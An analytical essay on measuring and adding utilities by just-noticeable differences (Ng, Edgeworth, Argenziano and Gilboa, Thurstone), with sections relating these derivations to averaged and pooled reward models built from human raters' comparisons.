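Ng (1981), in *Bentham or Nash*, compares this result with Edgeworth's. With finite sensibility, the unweighted sum follows from either treating just perceivable increments as equal across people or accepting the majority criterion. Ng considers the majority criterion the better foundation because someone who has never thought about comparing pleasures may still agree that noticed gains for half the population should outweigh losses the other half cannot detect.

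### Whether the chain holds

The delicate step is from "x equals y and y equals z" to "x equals z". Ada's own preferences do not follow this pattern. She is indifferent between x and y and between y and z, but she notices the two-unit gain from x to z and prefers z. Dirk likewise notices his loss from x to z. If individual indifference does not carry across two steps, it is unclear why society's should.

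Ng and the philosopher Peter Singer published the argument for philosophers in 1981, and intransitive indifference soon became the point of dispute. *Ng and Singer on Utilitarianism* (1983), a critical article, begins by contrasting a seemingly innocuous rule with the large conclusions that Ng and Singer drew from it with the help of intransitive indifference. In a reply with the same title, Ng and Singer (1983) state their assumption that social welfare does not jump when individual utilities change by an infinitesimal amount. They answer the point about transitivity more directly in *An argument for utilitarianism* (1990). Ada's indifference between x and y means that she can't tell them apart, whereas society's indifference in the derivation means that welfare in x and y is exactly equal, since anything above the boundary is an improvement and anything below it a deterioration. Exact equality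 of welfare is transitive, just as exact equality of length is.

The distinction is sound, but it assumes that social welfare has an exact value in every state. A critic could accept the criterion but reject the chain, on the grounds that society is only as discriminating as its members and that "neither better nor worse" is all one can say about x and y.

Giving up exact social indifference is not enough to avoid the argument, because one version does not rely on it. Starting again from x, Ada and Bram gain 1.01 while Clio and Dirk lose 1. Half the population notices a gain and nobody notices a loss, so the criterion counts this as a strict improvement. Next, Ada and Clio gain 1.01 while Bram and Dirk lose 1, which is another strict improvement. After both steps, Ada is up 2.02, Bram and Clio are up 0.01 each, and Dirk is down 2. After fifty rounds of these two steps, Ada has gained 101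 units, Dirk has lost 100, and Bram and Clio have each gained half a unit, which is too little for them to notice if they compare the end with the start. The criterion counts each of the hundred steps as an improvement. Denying that the whole sequence was an improvement requires giving up the principle that if b is better than a and c is better than b, then c is better than a. Some philosophers are prepared to do that, but it is a much bigger concession than giving up exact social indifference.

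The criterion itself is easier to attack. Under it, society should accept gains that half the people notice in exchange for losses that the other half don't notice, however large those losses are on any scale other than the losers' own ability to notice. Suppose Dirk is a poor observer of his own feelings, so his well-being has to fall four times as far as Ada's before he can tell. In each of the hundred steps he then loses up to four times what Ada gains, yet every step satisfies the criterion. Ng can't reply that an unnoticed loss is no loss, because his derivation needs Dirk's one-unit losses to be real in order to add up to a loss of 100.

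The criterion is acceptable to someone who already thinks that no person's unnoticeable loss is larger than another person's noticeable gain, which is close to Edgeworth's axiom. Argenziano and Gilboa, who derive a similar sum from choices alone, make the related objection that the criterion seems to assume addition from the start. Ng answers that the criterion only counts people, as nearly every voting rule does, and that just-noticeable differences (JNDs) are first counted in the theorem. The criterion's wording does refer only to counting people, but it uses the JND as the threshold for deciding whom to count.

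### Preference, happiness and what Ng wants to add up

The theorem concerns utilities that represent preferences, but Ng later argued that preferences are not what ultimately matters. In *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, Ng (1990) lists three reasons why a person may prefer an option that gives them less happiness, which he calls welfare. They may be ignorant of the consequences or bad at foreseeing them. They may care about other people, like a soldier who volunteers for a mission he knows will kill him, although he expects a fairly happy life if he stays at home. Or they may be irrational by their own admission, like someone who keeps watching television while agreeing that they would be better off getting up.

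The second case, concern for others, matters most when adding across people. Suppose a person's preferences give full weight to their own happiness and half weight to the happiness of everyone they love. If two friends love Clio, an extra unit of happiness for her raises the sum of preferences by 2, with 1 coming from her own preferences and a half from each friend's. An extra unit for Dirk, whom nobody loves, raises it by 1. Ng concludes that the sum should include happiness but not concern for others, because it already counts those others in full. He allows that a government may do better in practice by respecting people's preferences even when they are mistaken, since officials who override them also do harm.

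Happiness is an amount, unlike a ranking of options, and Ng argued for much of his career that it can be measured. *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability* gives an example for economists who accept only rankings. You prefer your present situation to the same situation plus an ant bite, and you prefer the ant bite to a pool of sulphuric acid. If preferences were only rankings, you could not say that the second preference is stronger. Ng also argues that a quantity can exist even when we can't measure it precisely. Someone may be unable to tell which of two oddly shaped containers holds more water, but the water in each still has a volume.

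The example is a good reply to people who think comparisons of strength are meaningless, but it is weaker evidence for using the JND as the unit. You can agree that the acid is much worse than the ant bite, both for you and for a stranger, without agreeing that one of your noticeable steps equals one of the stranger's.

Ng (1996), in *Happiness Surveys*, describes how one might count the steps. Since most things that affect happiness have consequences that spread over years, he would begin with something simple, such as two kinds of ice cream with the same fat content and different tastes. Careful repeated trials would show how many noticeable steps separate them for a particular person. Call the better ice cream x and the worse one y, and let z be some much worse change in the person's life. The researcher then offers a choice between y for certain and a gamble that gives x with probability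 a and z otherwise, and adjusts a until the person is indifferent. If the person maximises expected utility,

U(x) − U(y) = (1 − a) × [U(x) − U(z)].

If x and y are 3 JNDs apart and the person is indifferent at a = 0.99, then z lies 300 JNDs below x. One can thus use small differences, measured directly, to measure large ones. People often violate expected utility in experiments. Ng attributes most of the violations to effects that the experimenters left out, such as regret or the pleasure of gambling, and the rest to mistakes.

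Ng also tried a questionnaire based on just perceivable increments on 41 graduate students at a university in Beijing, after explaining it for about an hour. He reports that they favoured it over the usual kind, in which people tick "very happy" or "not too happy". This is thin evidence, and Ng partly admits this when he says that his explanations may have affected the answers.

Two of Ng's other arguments defend adding utilities, not the choice of unit. The first is against the Nash social welfare function, which multiplies people's welfare levels instead of adding them. Under multiplication, raising one person from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as raising another from 1,000 to 2,000, and Ng objects to letting a barely perceptible change outweigh an enormous one. The second is against giving extra weight to the utility of the badly off, which he thinks discounts the rich twice. An extra pound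 brings a rich person less utility than it brings a poor person, so a sum of utilities already favours the poor, and he sees no reason to discount the utility itself as well.

For everyday policy, Ng advises treating a dollar as a dollar in each project, whoever gains or loses it, and dealing with inequality through general taxes and transfers, rather than counting JNDs. In his 1997 defence of happiness, he concedes that measuring and comparing utility is in practice far harder than finding out what people prefer. Policymakers still have to compare people's utilities to decide how progressive taxes should be. They also have to do so where measures in money are missing, or where ignorance or irrationality makes them unreliable, as with hard drugs.

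The Swedish philosopher Lars Bergström came to a similar view of the unit by elimination. He found the proposals for comparing utility made by Harsanyi, Arrow, Hare, Brandt and several others unsatisfactory, but thought the oldest, the method of minimal units, acceptable from a utilitarian point of view. That qualification matters because a utilitarian needs some common unit, and so has a reason to accept the best one available. Someone not already committed to adding up utilities may just as well take the failure of the other methods as a reason to stop looking for one.

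### The sharp-eyed and the dull-eyed

Suppose Vera and Tom share an office and must agree on the lighting. Vera wants it bright and Tom wants it dim, and by every outward sign they feel equally strongly. But Vera can notice 20 steps in comfort between the dimmest setting and the brightest, and Tom only 5. Adding up just-noticeable differences (JNDs) gives Vera's preference 20 units and Tom's 5, so the lights are set bright. Four people like Tom would tie with her, and five would outvote her.

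Ng's first defence is that a difference in the stimulus should count only if it changes how well off the person feels. He says he can tell many shades of paint on his own fence apart without caring which one he has. If Vera sees more shades of brightness than Tom but is no more sensitive to the comfort they bring, her extra levels are ignored and the two count equally. This answers the crude objection that good eyesight would give a person more political weight.

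It doesn't remove the case as stated, where Vera has more steps of comfort. Edgeworth would have denied that the case was possible. If pleasure consists of noticeable steps, a person who passes through 20 of them gains more pleasure than a person who passes through 5, and they can't feel equally strongly, whatever they say. He defined a person with greater capacity for happiness as one who gets more pleasure from the same means, and concluded that such people should receive more of the means. He thought equality was the right distribution between people of equal capacity, or in a famine, when nobody's refined pleasures could make up for somebody else's hunger.

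Edgeworth also claimed that capacity rises with a being's place in the order of evolution, which let him assign larger shares to the people he thought more highly evolved. He admitted that some of these applications relied on supposed rather than measured differences in capacity, and none of them follows from the unit. But using a unit that counts some people's lives as containing more pleasure will lead to unequal shares as soon as anybody believes they have measured the difference. Ng's reply would have to be the general utilitarian one, that if Vera really does get more happiness out of the lighting, giving it to her is not favouritism.

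That reply's success depends on whether there is more to strength of feeling than the number of noticeable steps. Edgeworth's own picture of measurement suggests that there might be. He imagined a "hedonimeter", a machine that traces a person's pleasure from moment to moment, and he allowed its readings to differ from the verdict of consciousness according to a law of errors. The height of the pleasure and the error in the reading are then separate quantities, so Tom may have strong feelings and a bad hedonimeter. He would have few distinguishable levels because the readings blur together, and the blur would be no evidence of how high or low his pleasure goes. Edgeworth does not seem to have noticed that his analogy could be turned against his unit, perhaps because he thought a better machine would remove the errors.

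A defender can reply that the blur is in the mind itself, not in a separate machine, and that it is strange to speak of a difference in pleasure that the person feeling it can't detect. Edgeworth can reasonably say this because he ties pleasure to consciousness. It is harder for Ng to say because, as the case of Dirk showed, his derivation requires undetected differences to be real.

### The sum of JNDs and the average of rewards

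Ng's sum and the average of separate reward models are the same ranking under different names. Let u_i be rater i's utility on any scale, and let δ_i be the size of that rater's JND on the same scale. Ng rescales every utility so that the JND is 1, and then adds without weights. One can equally leave the scales alone and weight each utility by 1/δ_i. As Ng points out, this is only a difference in bookkeeping. Social welfare is in both cases

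W = u_1/δ_1 + u_2/δ_2 + … + u_n/δ_n.

In the Bradley–Terry model δ_i = ln 3/β_i, so u_i/δ_i = β_iu_i/ln 3. The average of the raters' separately fitted rewards, with β set to 1 in each fit, is

(1/n) × [β_1u_1 + … + β_nu_n] = (ln 3/n) × W,

apart from an arbitrary constant. Since ln 3/n is the same for every response, the two formulas always rank responses in the same order. When Ines gains 1 from x and Omar loses 1, she gains 3.64 JNDs and he loses 0.91, a total of 2.73. Multiplying by ln 3/2 gives 1.5, which is the averaged gap between x and y. The 75% convention makes no difference to the ranking. If a JND meant being right in 90% of trials, every δ_i would double and W would halve for all responses. This holds for averages of separate models but not always for pooled training.

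The two theories match in their arithmetic but describe raters differently. Ng's person has no preference below one unit, whereas a Bradley–Terry rater has no such threshold and still picks the better response 63% of the time at a gap of half a JND. Repeated comparisons could therefore reveal differences that Ng's person would never report. This arguably helps Ng's argument, which requires utility below the threshold, by giving that utility some observable content.

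A greater difference is that the JND in a reward model has no duration. For Edgeworth a JND is a change in felt pleasure during a unit of time, and Ng insists on the duration. One house may be only just noticeably better than another, but he would live in it for years, so he expects the gain in utility to be many times larger than the gain from a just noticeably better cup of coffee. He therefore compares only steps on the same time scale. If 75% of a rater's answers favour one reply about a mortgage over another, and 75% favour one version of a limerick over another, training a reward model assigns both pairs a gap of 1.10, although the mortgage may affect someone for thirty years.

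A rater's choice also need not express the rater's own happiness. Someone who compares two explanations of a tax rule for a stranger may prefer the accurate one without being any happier for it. A careful rater may choose more consistently than a tired one without enjoying the better answer more. Ng wanted to count steps with things like ice cream, which people value almost entirely for the taste, and he thought that direct counting became almost impossible once later effects mattered. Raters mostly compare writing that somebody wants for its later effects.

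## Deriving the same rule from choices alone: Argenziano and Gilboa

Ng's derivation starts from a rule about how many people notice a change, and he ultimately wants to add up happiness. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, reach the same sum from preferences alone. They write for economists who accept only people's choices as evidence, and who mostly think such evidence can't show that one person's gain is larger than another's loss. Argenziano and Gilboa trace this view to the textbook assumption that consumers notice every difference, however small. Real people miss small differences, and Argenziano and Gilboa use the size of those differences as the common unit.

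### Coffee, sugar and the threshold

The model comes from *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956), in which the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce built a theory for people like Ng's coffee drinker, whose indifference isn't transitive. *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) repeats Luce's example. Someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five gets 401 cups, in which the sugar rises from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. The drinker is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but prefers the first to the last.

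Luce called preferences of this kind a semiorder. The definition that Suzuki gives has three conditions:

- Nobody prefers an option to itself.
- Someone who prefers w to x and y to z also prefers w to z or y to x.
- Someone who prefers w to x and x to y also, for any other option z, prefers w to z or z to y.

The last condition means that when two options are two noticeable steps apart, no third option can be indistinguishable from both. For a finite set of options, Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved that these conditions hold exactly when there is a utility function u and a positive threshold δ such that the person prefers x to y if and only if

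u(x) − u(y) > δ.

In the textbook model, which has no threshold, utility only ranks the options, so u and its cube describe the same choices. The threshold removes most of this freedom. If δ is 1, for example, we can keep the whole part of each utility and square the fractional part, so that 0.5 becomes 0.25 and 3.2 becomes 3.04. Differences above 1 stay above 1 and the others stay at or below it, so the new numbers describe the same choices. Within one step of length δ, the scale can stretch in any increasing way, but utilities exactly δ apart must stay exactly δ apart.

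The number of steps between two options is therefore nearly fixed. If x is between four and five steps better than y, and y is between one and two steps better than z, this is true for every utility function that fits the person's choices. So it makes sense to say that the person prefers x to y more strongly than y to z. The only other freedom is to multiply u and δ by the same number, and setting δ = 1 removes it, as setting β = 1 does in a reward model.

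Argenziano and Gilboa (2016) point out in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, an earlier version of their paper, that a semiorder covers both cups that a person can't tell apart and drinks, such as coffee and tea, that the person can easily tell apart but likes equally. So δ, like a JND of reward, is a threshold of preference, although most of their examples concern perception.

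### Consistency

In the version with several people, each person has their own bundle of goods, and a planner ranks the possible ways of distributing them. The planner's preferences also form a semiorder, with welfare function u_0 and threshold δ_0. Argenziano and Gilboa impose one condition, which they call Consistency. If everyone else's bundle stays the same, the planner prefers giving any person i the bundle x_i rather than y_i if and only if i prefers x_i to y_i.

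The planner must therefore be exactly as sensitive to i's situation as i is. If i prefers the change and nobody else's bundle changes, the planner has no reason to disagree. If i doesn't notice the change, she treats it as too small to worry about, much as tax offices round returns to whole amounts.

The theorem has some technical assumptions, such as that utility changes continuously and that anyone could always be noticeably better or worse off. Given these, Consistency holds exactly when welfare depends on people's utilities through a continuous function that rises with each of them, and when

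u_0(x) = c + (δ_0/δ_1)u_1(x_1) + … + (δ_0/δ_n)u_n(x_n)

for all distributions x on a JND grid. On such a grid, each person's utilities differ between any two distributions by a whole number of that person's own JNDs. The constant c may differ from one grid to another.

Each person's weight is thus the inverse of their JND, but the abstract of the 2018 paper describes the weights as "proportional to individual jnd's". Argenziano and Gilboa (2019) kept this wording in the abstract of the *Economic Journal* version, *Perception-theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, whereas the 2016 abstract correctly has the inverse. Anyone who reads only the 2018 or 2019 abstract would get the weights backwards. If Tom's JND is four times Vera's on some common scale, a unit of his utility has a quarter of the weight of hers under the theorem, but four times the weight under the wording of those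 abstracts.

### Why Consistency leads to a sum

In the main step of the proof, the planner's threshold is 1 and Tom's utility rises by exactly one of his JNDs, while everyone else's stays the same. Tom doesn't prefer the new situation, because a preference needs a difference of more than one JND. By Consistency the planner doesn't prefer it either, so welfare has risen by at most 1. If Tom's utility instead rises by slightly more than one JND, he prefers the new situation, so the planner does too, and welfare has risen by more than 1. This holds however small the excess, and welfare changes continuously, so raising Tom's utility by one JND must raise welfare by exactly 1.

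The argument doesn't depend on how well off Tom is or what anyone else has, so a JND for Vera is also worth exactly 1, from any starting point. If Vera gains three JNDs and Tom loses two, welfare rises by 1. Repeating this reasoning for every person and every whole JND gives welfare as the sum of everyone's utilities, measured in JNDs.

Equal weights and addition both come from the ban on the planner being more sensitive than the person. Without it, she could multiply Tom's weight by 4 and still agree with every preference he has, but she would start to respond when he had gained only a quarter of a JND. She also wouldn't have to add utilities. She could, for example, respond to smaller improvements for people who are badly off.

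So the theorem depends on more than choices, though the claim that choice data suffice might suggest otherwise. Choices reveal how many JNDs each person gains or loses, and Consistency adds the ethical claim that a JND matters equally whoever has it. Argenziano and Gilboa accept that Consistency involves an implicit comparison of different people's JNDs. They also show that a fully discriminating planner would instead need an explicit rule that she doesn't care who receives an improvement of exactly one JND, which is close to Edgeworth's axiom.

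Whether the ban is reasonable depends on why Tom fails to notice the difference. If it doesn't affect his life, a planner seems to have little reason to care. But a doctor may see a patient's health declining before the patient feels anything, and few people would want the doctor to wait. Argenziano and Gilboa can reply that a slow decline eventually passes the patient's threshold, and then the planner's. In their model, unnoticed losses still lower welfare, but the planner doesn't respond until the total loss is large enough.

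Argenziano and Gilboa raise a different doubt in the 2016 version. If the n people were n goods in one shopper's basket, Consistency would imply that the shopper's value for bread never depends on how much butter they have, which is plainly too strong. They defend the axiom for separate people by arguing that each person's JND depends only on that person's own bundle. This is plausible for bread but less so for goods that people value because they have more of them than their neighbours.

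### Between the grid points

Away from the grid, the theorem guarantees only that welfare is continuous and rises with each person's utility. Even so, the sum can misrank two options only when their totals differ by less than one JND per person. Suppose a change lowers the total by at least n JNDs in a population of n. Rounding each person's change up to a whole number of JNDs adds less than n JNDs in all, so the rounded total is still negative. Welfare follows the sum exactly for whole steps, so the rounded change lowers welfare. The actual change leaves no one better off than the rounded one does, so it lowers welfare too.

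That is a modest error for large redistributions, but raters often disagree about responses that are close in quality. Ines gains 3.64 JNDs from response x, and each rater like Omar loses 0.91. With Ines and three such raters, the total across the four people favours x by only 0.91 JNDs, so the theorem alone doesn't settle which response is better.

As a repair, Argenziano and Gilboa suggest defining a threshold for every accuracy from 50% to 100%, not only the 75% used for the usual JND. Near 50% the threshold is tiny, so the grid becomes very fine. They warn that this requires Consistency at every level of accuracy and further axioms to connect the levels.

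The Bradley–Terry model already provides most of the connection. The threshold for accuracy p is ln(p/(1 − p))/β, which is 1.10/β at 75% and 0.04/β at 51%, so the grid at 51% is about 27 times finer. If the planner's own choices also follow a Bradley–Terry curve, and she agrees with each person at every accuracy level, then the sum holds everywhere, not only on a grid. She would have to choose x in 51% of trials whenever the only person affected does. This is an odd requirement for a government but a natural one for a reward model, whose scores convert directly into such percentages.

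### Parking spaces and taxes

To show that people already reason in this way, Argenziano and Gilboa describe two colleagues, Jim, who uses a wheelchair, and Bob, who can walk. There is one reserved parking space beside their building, and most people would give it to Jim because getting around is harder for him. Argenziano and Gilboa express "harder" in JNDs. If the person without the space has to climb two steps, Bob won't notice the difference but Jim will. They make the same argument for giving an elderly passenger a seat on the bus.

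Their other main case is progressive taxation. A starving person notices even ten cents' worth of bread, but someone who spends $500 a day would probably not notice another dollar's worth. Weber's law, a rule of thumb from nineteenth-century psychology, holds that the smallest noticeable change in a stimulus is a constant fraction of the stimulus. If that fraction is 5% for income, a $100 tax lowers a monthly income of $1,000 by 2.2 JNDs and one of $10,000 by 0.2.

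The arithmetic supports a more extreme tax than the progressive one Argenziano and Gilboa want to explain. If everyone has the same 5% threshold, the way to raise a given sum with the smallest total loss in JNDs is to tax only the richest person until they are level with the next richest, then tax those two, and so on. Any milder scheme needs a further reason, such as the effect of taxes on work, which their model leaves out.

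The JND sum agrees with common moral judgements in these cases, but they don't show that the JND is the reason. Jim suffers more from the walk by any ordinary measure, so any sensible unit of hardship would favour giving him the space. A test of the unit needs a case in which the hardship differs from what the person notices. Suppose Jim's injury also dulled his sense of effort, so that he could no longer tell a hard journey from a very hard one. He would lose fewer JNDs by parking far away, and the sum would shift in Bob's favour, although the journey would strain Jim's body just as much.

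### The wine connoisseur

Argenziano and Gilboa give an example that is difficult for their own rule. A connoisseur and a layperson are to share two bottles of wine, one excellent and one ordinary. The connoisseur perceives many JNDs between the wines, while the layperson hardly notices the difference. Adding up JNDs gives the excellent bottle to the connoisseur. They concede that favouring the more sensitive person can look "counter-intuitive if not blatantly outrageous".

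Argenziano and Gilboa's explanation is that people can learn taste. The connoisseur probably learned by drinking good wine, perhaps because she could afford it, and it seems unfair to reward her again for that advantage. They add a second period to the model. A person who drinks an amount w of good wine gets A × log(1 + w) JNDs of enjoyment, where A is the person's sensitivity. Drinking w in the first period raises that sensitivity to A + B(1 − e^(−w)) in the second, where B is the person's ability to learn. Giving the layperson some good wine in the first period produces fewer JNDs in that period, but the layperson can then enjoy good wine more in the second.

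Whether this is enough to give the layperson a share depends on the numbers. Suppose four bottles of good wine are available in each period. The connoisseur has A = 2 and nothing left to learn, and the layperson has A = 0. If the layperson has B = 2, and so could almost match the connoisseur, the best plan gives the layperson about 1.2 bottles in the first period. This yields a total of 6.46 JNDs, barely above the 6.44 from giving the connoisseur everything. If B = 1, the best plan gives the layperson nothing in either period. Argenziano and Gilboa are right that more periods would strengthen the case for teaching, but even then the layperson would receive wine only because it increases future JNDs, not because the starting point is unfair.

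The reply fails when B = 0. Argenziano and Gilboa suggest that differences in sensitivity may come from past consumption. This is often true for wine, but colour-blindness doesn't come from a lack of exposure to colour. A person who can't learn to notice the difference gets none of the good wine, however many periods there are.

This result is sometimes acceptable. If someone has lost their sense of smell and gets little from either wine, giving them the ordinary bottle seems sensible, because they lose almost nothing. But Tom cares about the office lighting as much as Vera does and merely notices fewer steps. If practice can't change that, he will lose every dispute over the lights. Teaching answers the complaint that the connoisseur had an unfair start, but it doesn't help someone who feels strongly and can't tell fine differences apart. Under the same sum, Jim gets his parking space because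 a disability made him notice more, while a person whose disability made them notice less would get less.

### One cent from everybody

Argenziano and Gilboa also argue that Consistency is easier to accept than Ng's majority criterion. They describe a scheme in which everyone gives one cent to the same person. No donor notices the loss, and the recipient becomes rich. A planner who approved every change that somebody notices as a gain and nobody notices as a loss would approve this one, and then further rounds with different recipients. Once everyone has had a turn, they all have exactly what they started with, although the planner counted every round as an improvement.

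Consistency avoids this because it applies only when all bundles but one stay exactly the same. Argenziano and Gilboa also object on moral grounds that taking amounts too small to notice feels like deception by fine print. They say Ng's criterion permits such taking. With two people, the criterion counts it as an improvement when a cent passes from one who doesn't notice the loss to one who notices the gain, because half the population gains noticeably and nobody loses noticeably.

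In a reply to the published article, Ng points out that his criterion doesn't support the scheme with many donors, because only one person notices a gain and the criterion requires that half of the people do. In the two-person case, he accepts the transfer if it has no other drawbacks. He argues that it also increases Argenziano and Gilboa's own sum, since one person gains more than a JND and the other loses less than one.

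He is right about the welfare function, even between grid points. But their planner also has a threshold. If one person gains 1.2 JNDs and the other loses 0.4, the sum rises by 0.8, which the planner does not count as a noticeable improvement. If the loss were only 0.1, the sum would rise by 1.1 and she would prefer the transfer. So the two approaches agree on which outcome has more welfare but can disagree on whether society should have a preference.

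The scheme with many donors also shows that the sum includes unnoticed losses. Suppose a million people each earn $30,000 a year, a JND is 5% of income, and the sum holds for fractions of a JND. Each donor loses about seven millionths of a JND by giving a cent, and together they lose 6.8 JNDs. The recipient's income rises to $40,000, a gain of 5.9 JNDs, so the scheme lowers welfare.

There is no dispute about the theorem itself. Argenziano and Gilboa call their rule weighted utilitarianism and Ng calls his unweighted, but the only difference is that they divide by each JND while adding utilities and he divides before adding. Argenziano and Gilboa read Ng's reply and agreed that it clarified how the two results relate.

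### Private goods and shared responses

Ng's more serious point is that Consistency assumes a change in Bob's bundle alone leaves everyone else unaffected. That is true only if shared goods, such as public parks, stay the same and nobody cares what Bob has, whether from envy, affection or dislike of his cigarette smoke. Economists often make both assumptions when they study markets, but usually make neither in social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences into a collective decision.

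Ng proposes holding everyone else's utility fixed instead of their bundles. The same proof then works for any kind of change. He also argues that someone who accepts the sum for private goods has no good reason to reject it elsewhere. His argument holds if welfare depends only on how well off each person is, because the source of a gain then doesn't matter. But someone who thinks fairness or rights also count in public decisions could accept the sum for private goods and reject it for those decisions.

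Under Ng's version, ordinary purchases no longer provide enough evidence, because they show which bundle Bob prefers but not whether everybody else's utility stayed the same. Ng expects market data to be too coarse to reveal JNDs even for private goods, so researchers would need experiments.

A reward model shared by all raters is very different from the private case, because training chooses between response x and response y for everyone at once. No change of response alters only Omar's bundle, so Consistency in its original form never applies. Ng's version needs a pair of responses that Omar ranks and to which every other rater is exactly indifferent. Such pairs may exist, but they are very hard to confirm. Even if each rater answered the same comparison 100 times, a rater who picks x 55% of the time would often look the same as one who picks it 50% of the time. A 55% rate corresponds to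 a gap of 0.18 JNDs, and across a thousand such raters the gaps would add up to 183 JNDs, far more than Omar's preference is likely to contribute.

Even if the necessary pairs did exist, pooled training would satisfy Consistency on each of them without producing the sum. With three raters, if one gains exactly one JND from x and the others are indifferent, x gets 75%, 50% and 50% of their answers, or 58.3% overall. If 58.3% is the planner's threshold, x's share exceeds it exactly when the one affected rater gains more than a JND, whichever rater that is. Now suppose one rater gains three JNDs while the other two lose one each. The sum is +1, so x should be exactly at the threshold, but its pooled share is only 48.8%, and y wins.

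The theorem doesn't apply because it assumes a single welfare function whose differences add up along a chain. If training moved from y to x one JND and one rater at a time, the pooled answers would imply three steps up and two down, with a net gain of 0.34 reward units. Comparing x and y directly gives a gap of −0.05. No single set of scores can match both results, as with the three responses that Ines and Omar compared. Averaging separately fitted models avoids the problem because each rater's gaps add up.

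Argenziano and Gilboa also thought that a weight based on the JND would be hard to manipulate, because someone who pretends to notice less lowers their own weight, and nobody can fake noticing a difference they can't detect. This holds for tasks with right answers, such as judging which of two objects is heavier. But raters who compare responses by preference can appear as discerning as they like by following a simple rule, such as always choosing the shorter response.

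Giving each user a personal reward model would make responses close to private goods again, since Ines's response could change while Omar's stayed the same. Consistency would then be easy to accept if users don't care about one another's responses. But Ines and Omar would no longer have to agree on a response, and the weights would matter only where users compete for something else, such as limited computing time.

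## The unit as a measuring convention: Thurstone and choice models

Argenziano and Gilboa claim that consumers' real choices make it possible, at least in principle, to compare different people's gains "on a scientific basis". Those who developed methods for building scales from choices mostly claimed less. In their tradition, choice noise is a good unit for measuring differences in one person's utility. It can show that Omar's step from y to x is larger than his step from z to y, but not how his steps compare in size with Ines's. Similarly, two maps without scale bars each show which towns are farther apart, but not whether a centimetre covers more ground on one map than on the other.

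Luce's *Inherent individual differences in utility* stresses that a utility scale is part of a scientist's description of someone's choices, not a property of the person choosing. If so, the scientist also picked the unit and could have picked another.

### Thurstone's law

Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. A judge can't measure excellence directly but can say which of two specimens is better. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone showed how to turn such answers into distances between specimens.

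Thurstone reasoned that because a judge's answers are inconsistent, the impression a specimen makes must fluctuate. He called this impression the discriminal process and deliberately left open whether it was mental, neural or chemical. The most common impression fixes the specimen's place on the scale. The standard deviation of the impressions is the specimen's discriminal dispersion, which is larger for more ambiguous specimens.

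The law of comparative judgment links these quantities to the share of answers that favour one specimen:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

S₁ and S₂ are the places of the two specimens on the scale, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their dispersions. The value x₁₂ is read off a normal curve from the share of judgements that prefer the first specimen, and is 0 at 50%, 0.674 at 75% and 1 at 84%. The correlation between the two impressions is r. A judge in a generous mood may see more merit in both specimens, which makes r positive. Seeing one fine specimen may make the other look worse, which makes r negative. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions.

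The law has too many unknowns to solve for, because each new pair of specimens could have its own r. Thurstone therefore described five cases, adding assumptions step by step.

| Case | Added assumption | Unknowns for n specimens | Fewest specimens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One judge answers each pair many times; r is the same for all pairs | 2n − 1 | 5 |
| II | Many judges answer each pair once, and their impressions follow a normal curve | 2n − 1 | 5 |
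| III | r is zero | 2n − 2 | 4 |
| IV | The dispersions differ only a little | 2n − 2 | 4 |
| V | All the dispersions are equal | n − 1 | 2 |

In Case I, for example, five specimens give ten pairs and so ten equations, enough to find the nine unknowns. The analyst still has to choose one specimen's position on the scale as zero and its dispersion as the unit.

In Case V the common dispersion is the unit, and the law simplifies to S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 × x₁₂. Suppose the first specimen is preferred in 84 out of 100 judgements. About 84% of a normal curve lies below one standard deviation above the mean, so x₁₂ is 1 and the specimens are 1.41 dispersions apart. This equals one standard deviation of the difference, so the gap is 1 in a probit model with β = 1.

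That distance depends heavily on the assumptions. If the impressions are correlated at r = 0.5, the same 84% corresponds to a distance of 1, and at r = −0.5 it corresponds to 1.73. If r is zero but the second specimen has twice the dispersion of the first, the distance is 2.24. Thurstone thought Case V good enough for rough measurement, but said that nobody should assume equal dispersions "without experimental test". His 1932 paper *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* gives a criterion for deciding between Case III and Case V. The standard reward model also assumes equal dispersions, with logistic noise, for every response and every rater.

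Case II also assumes that impressions follow a normal curve across a group of judges. Thurstone did not need this assumption for a single judge, because he spaced the scale to make that judge's impressions normal. He called the result "at best an artificial construct". The spacing can still be tested, because a scale that makes the impressions of one specimen normal should also make those of neighbouring specimens normal. Thurstone considered the assumption about groups safe for handwriting as long as the judges were not split by prejudices for or against particular features. Raters of chatbot answers often are split this way, with some wanting brevity and others detail.

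He also saw that one-sided answers give poor estimates of distance. When nearly everyone prefers the same specimen, one or two stray answers can change the estimate a lot. For the same number of judgements, his weighting gives a pair that splits 99 to 1 about a ninth of the weight of a pair that splits 55 to 45.

### Whether equally noticed differences are equal

Fechner had measured a sensation by counting the JNDs between its stimulus and the faintest one a person can detect. Suppose Weber's law holds and the smallest increase in weight people notice is 5%. Going from 100 grams to 200 then takes 14.2 JNDs, and so does going from 200 to 400. If every JND is an equal step in sensation, each doubling of the weight adds the same amount of felt heaviness. Sensation therefore grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, which is Fechner's law.

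There was a long dispute over whether just noticeable differences (JNDs) are equal. Thurstone observes in *Psychophysical Analysis* that psychologists had traditionally made them equal by definition. He thought this combined two separate questions, and he distinguished them in *Three Psychophysical Laws*. Weber's law concerns how often people confuse two stimuli and does not involve sensation. Fechner's law concerns how far apart stimuli seem, and it could be true of someone who never confused any. It can be tested without counting errors, by asking people to pick out stimuli that look evenly spaced.

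Thurstone (1927), in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, gives an example in which the two come apart. Several hundred judges compare three samples of handwriting, A, B and C. They agree fairly closely about A, less about B and least about C. Let the dispersions be 1, 1.5 and 2.25, and let B stand 1 unit above A, and C stand 1.5 units above B. The law then gives

- B over A: 1/√(1 + 2.25) = 0.555, a share of 71%;
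- C over B: 1.5/√(2.25 + 5.06) = 0.555, also 71%.

The judges notice both differences equally often, though the second is 50% larger than the first. Judges can also notice equal differences at different rates. If B and C are equally good but C is harder to judge, judges will perhaps prefer B to a poor sample A 90 or 95% of the time, but prefer C to A only 70 or 80% of the time.

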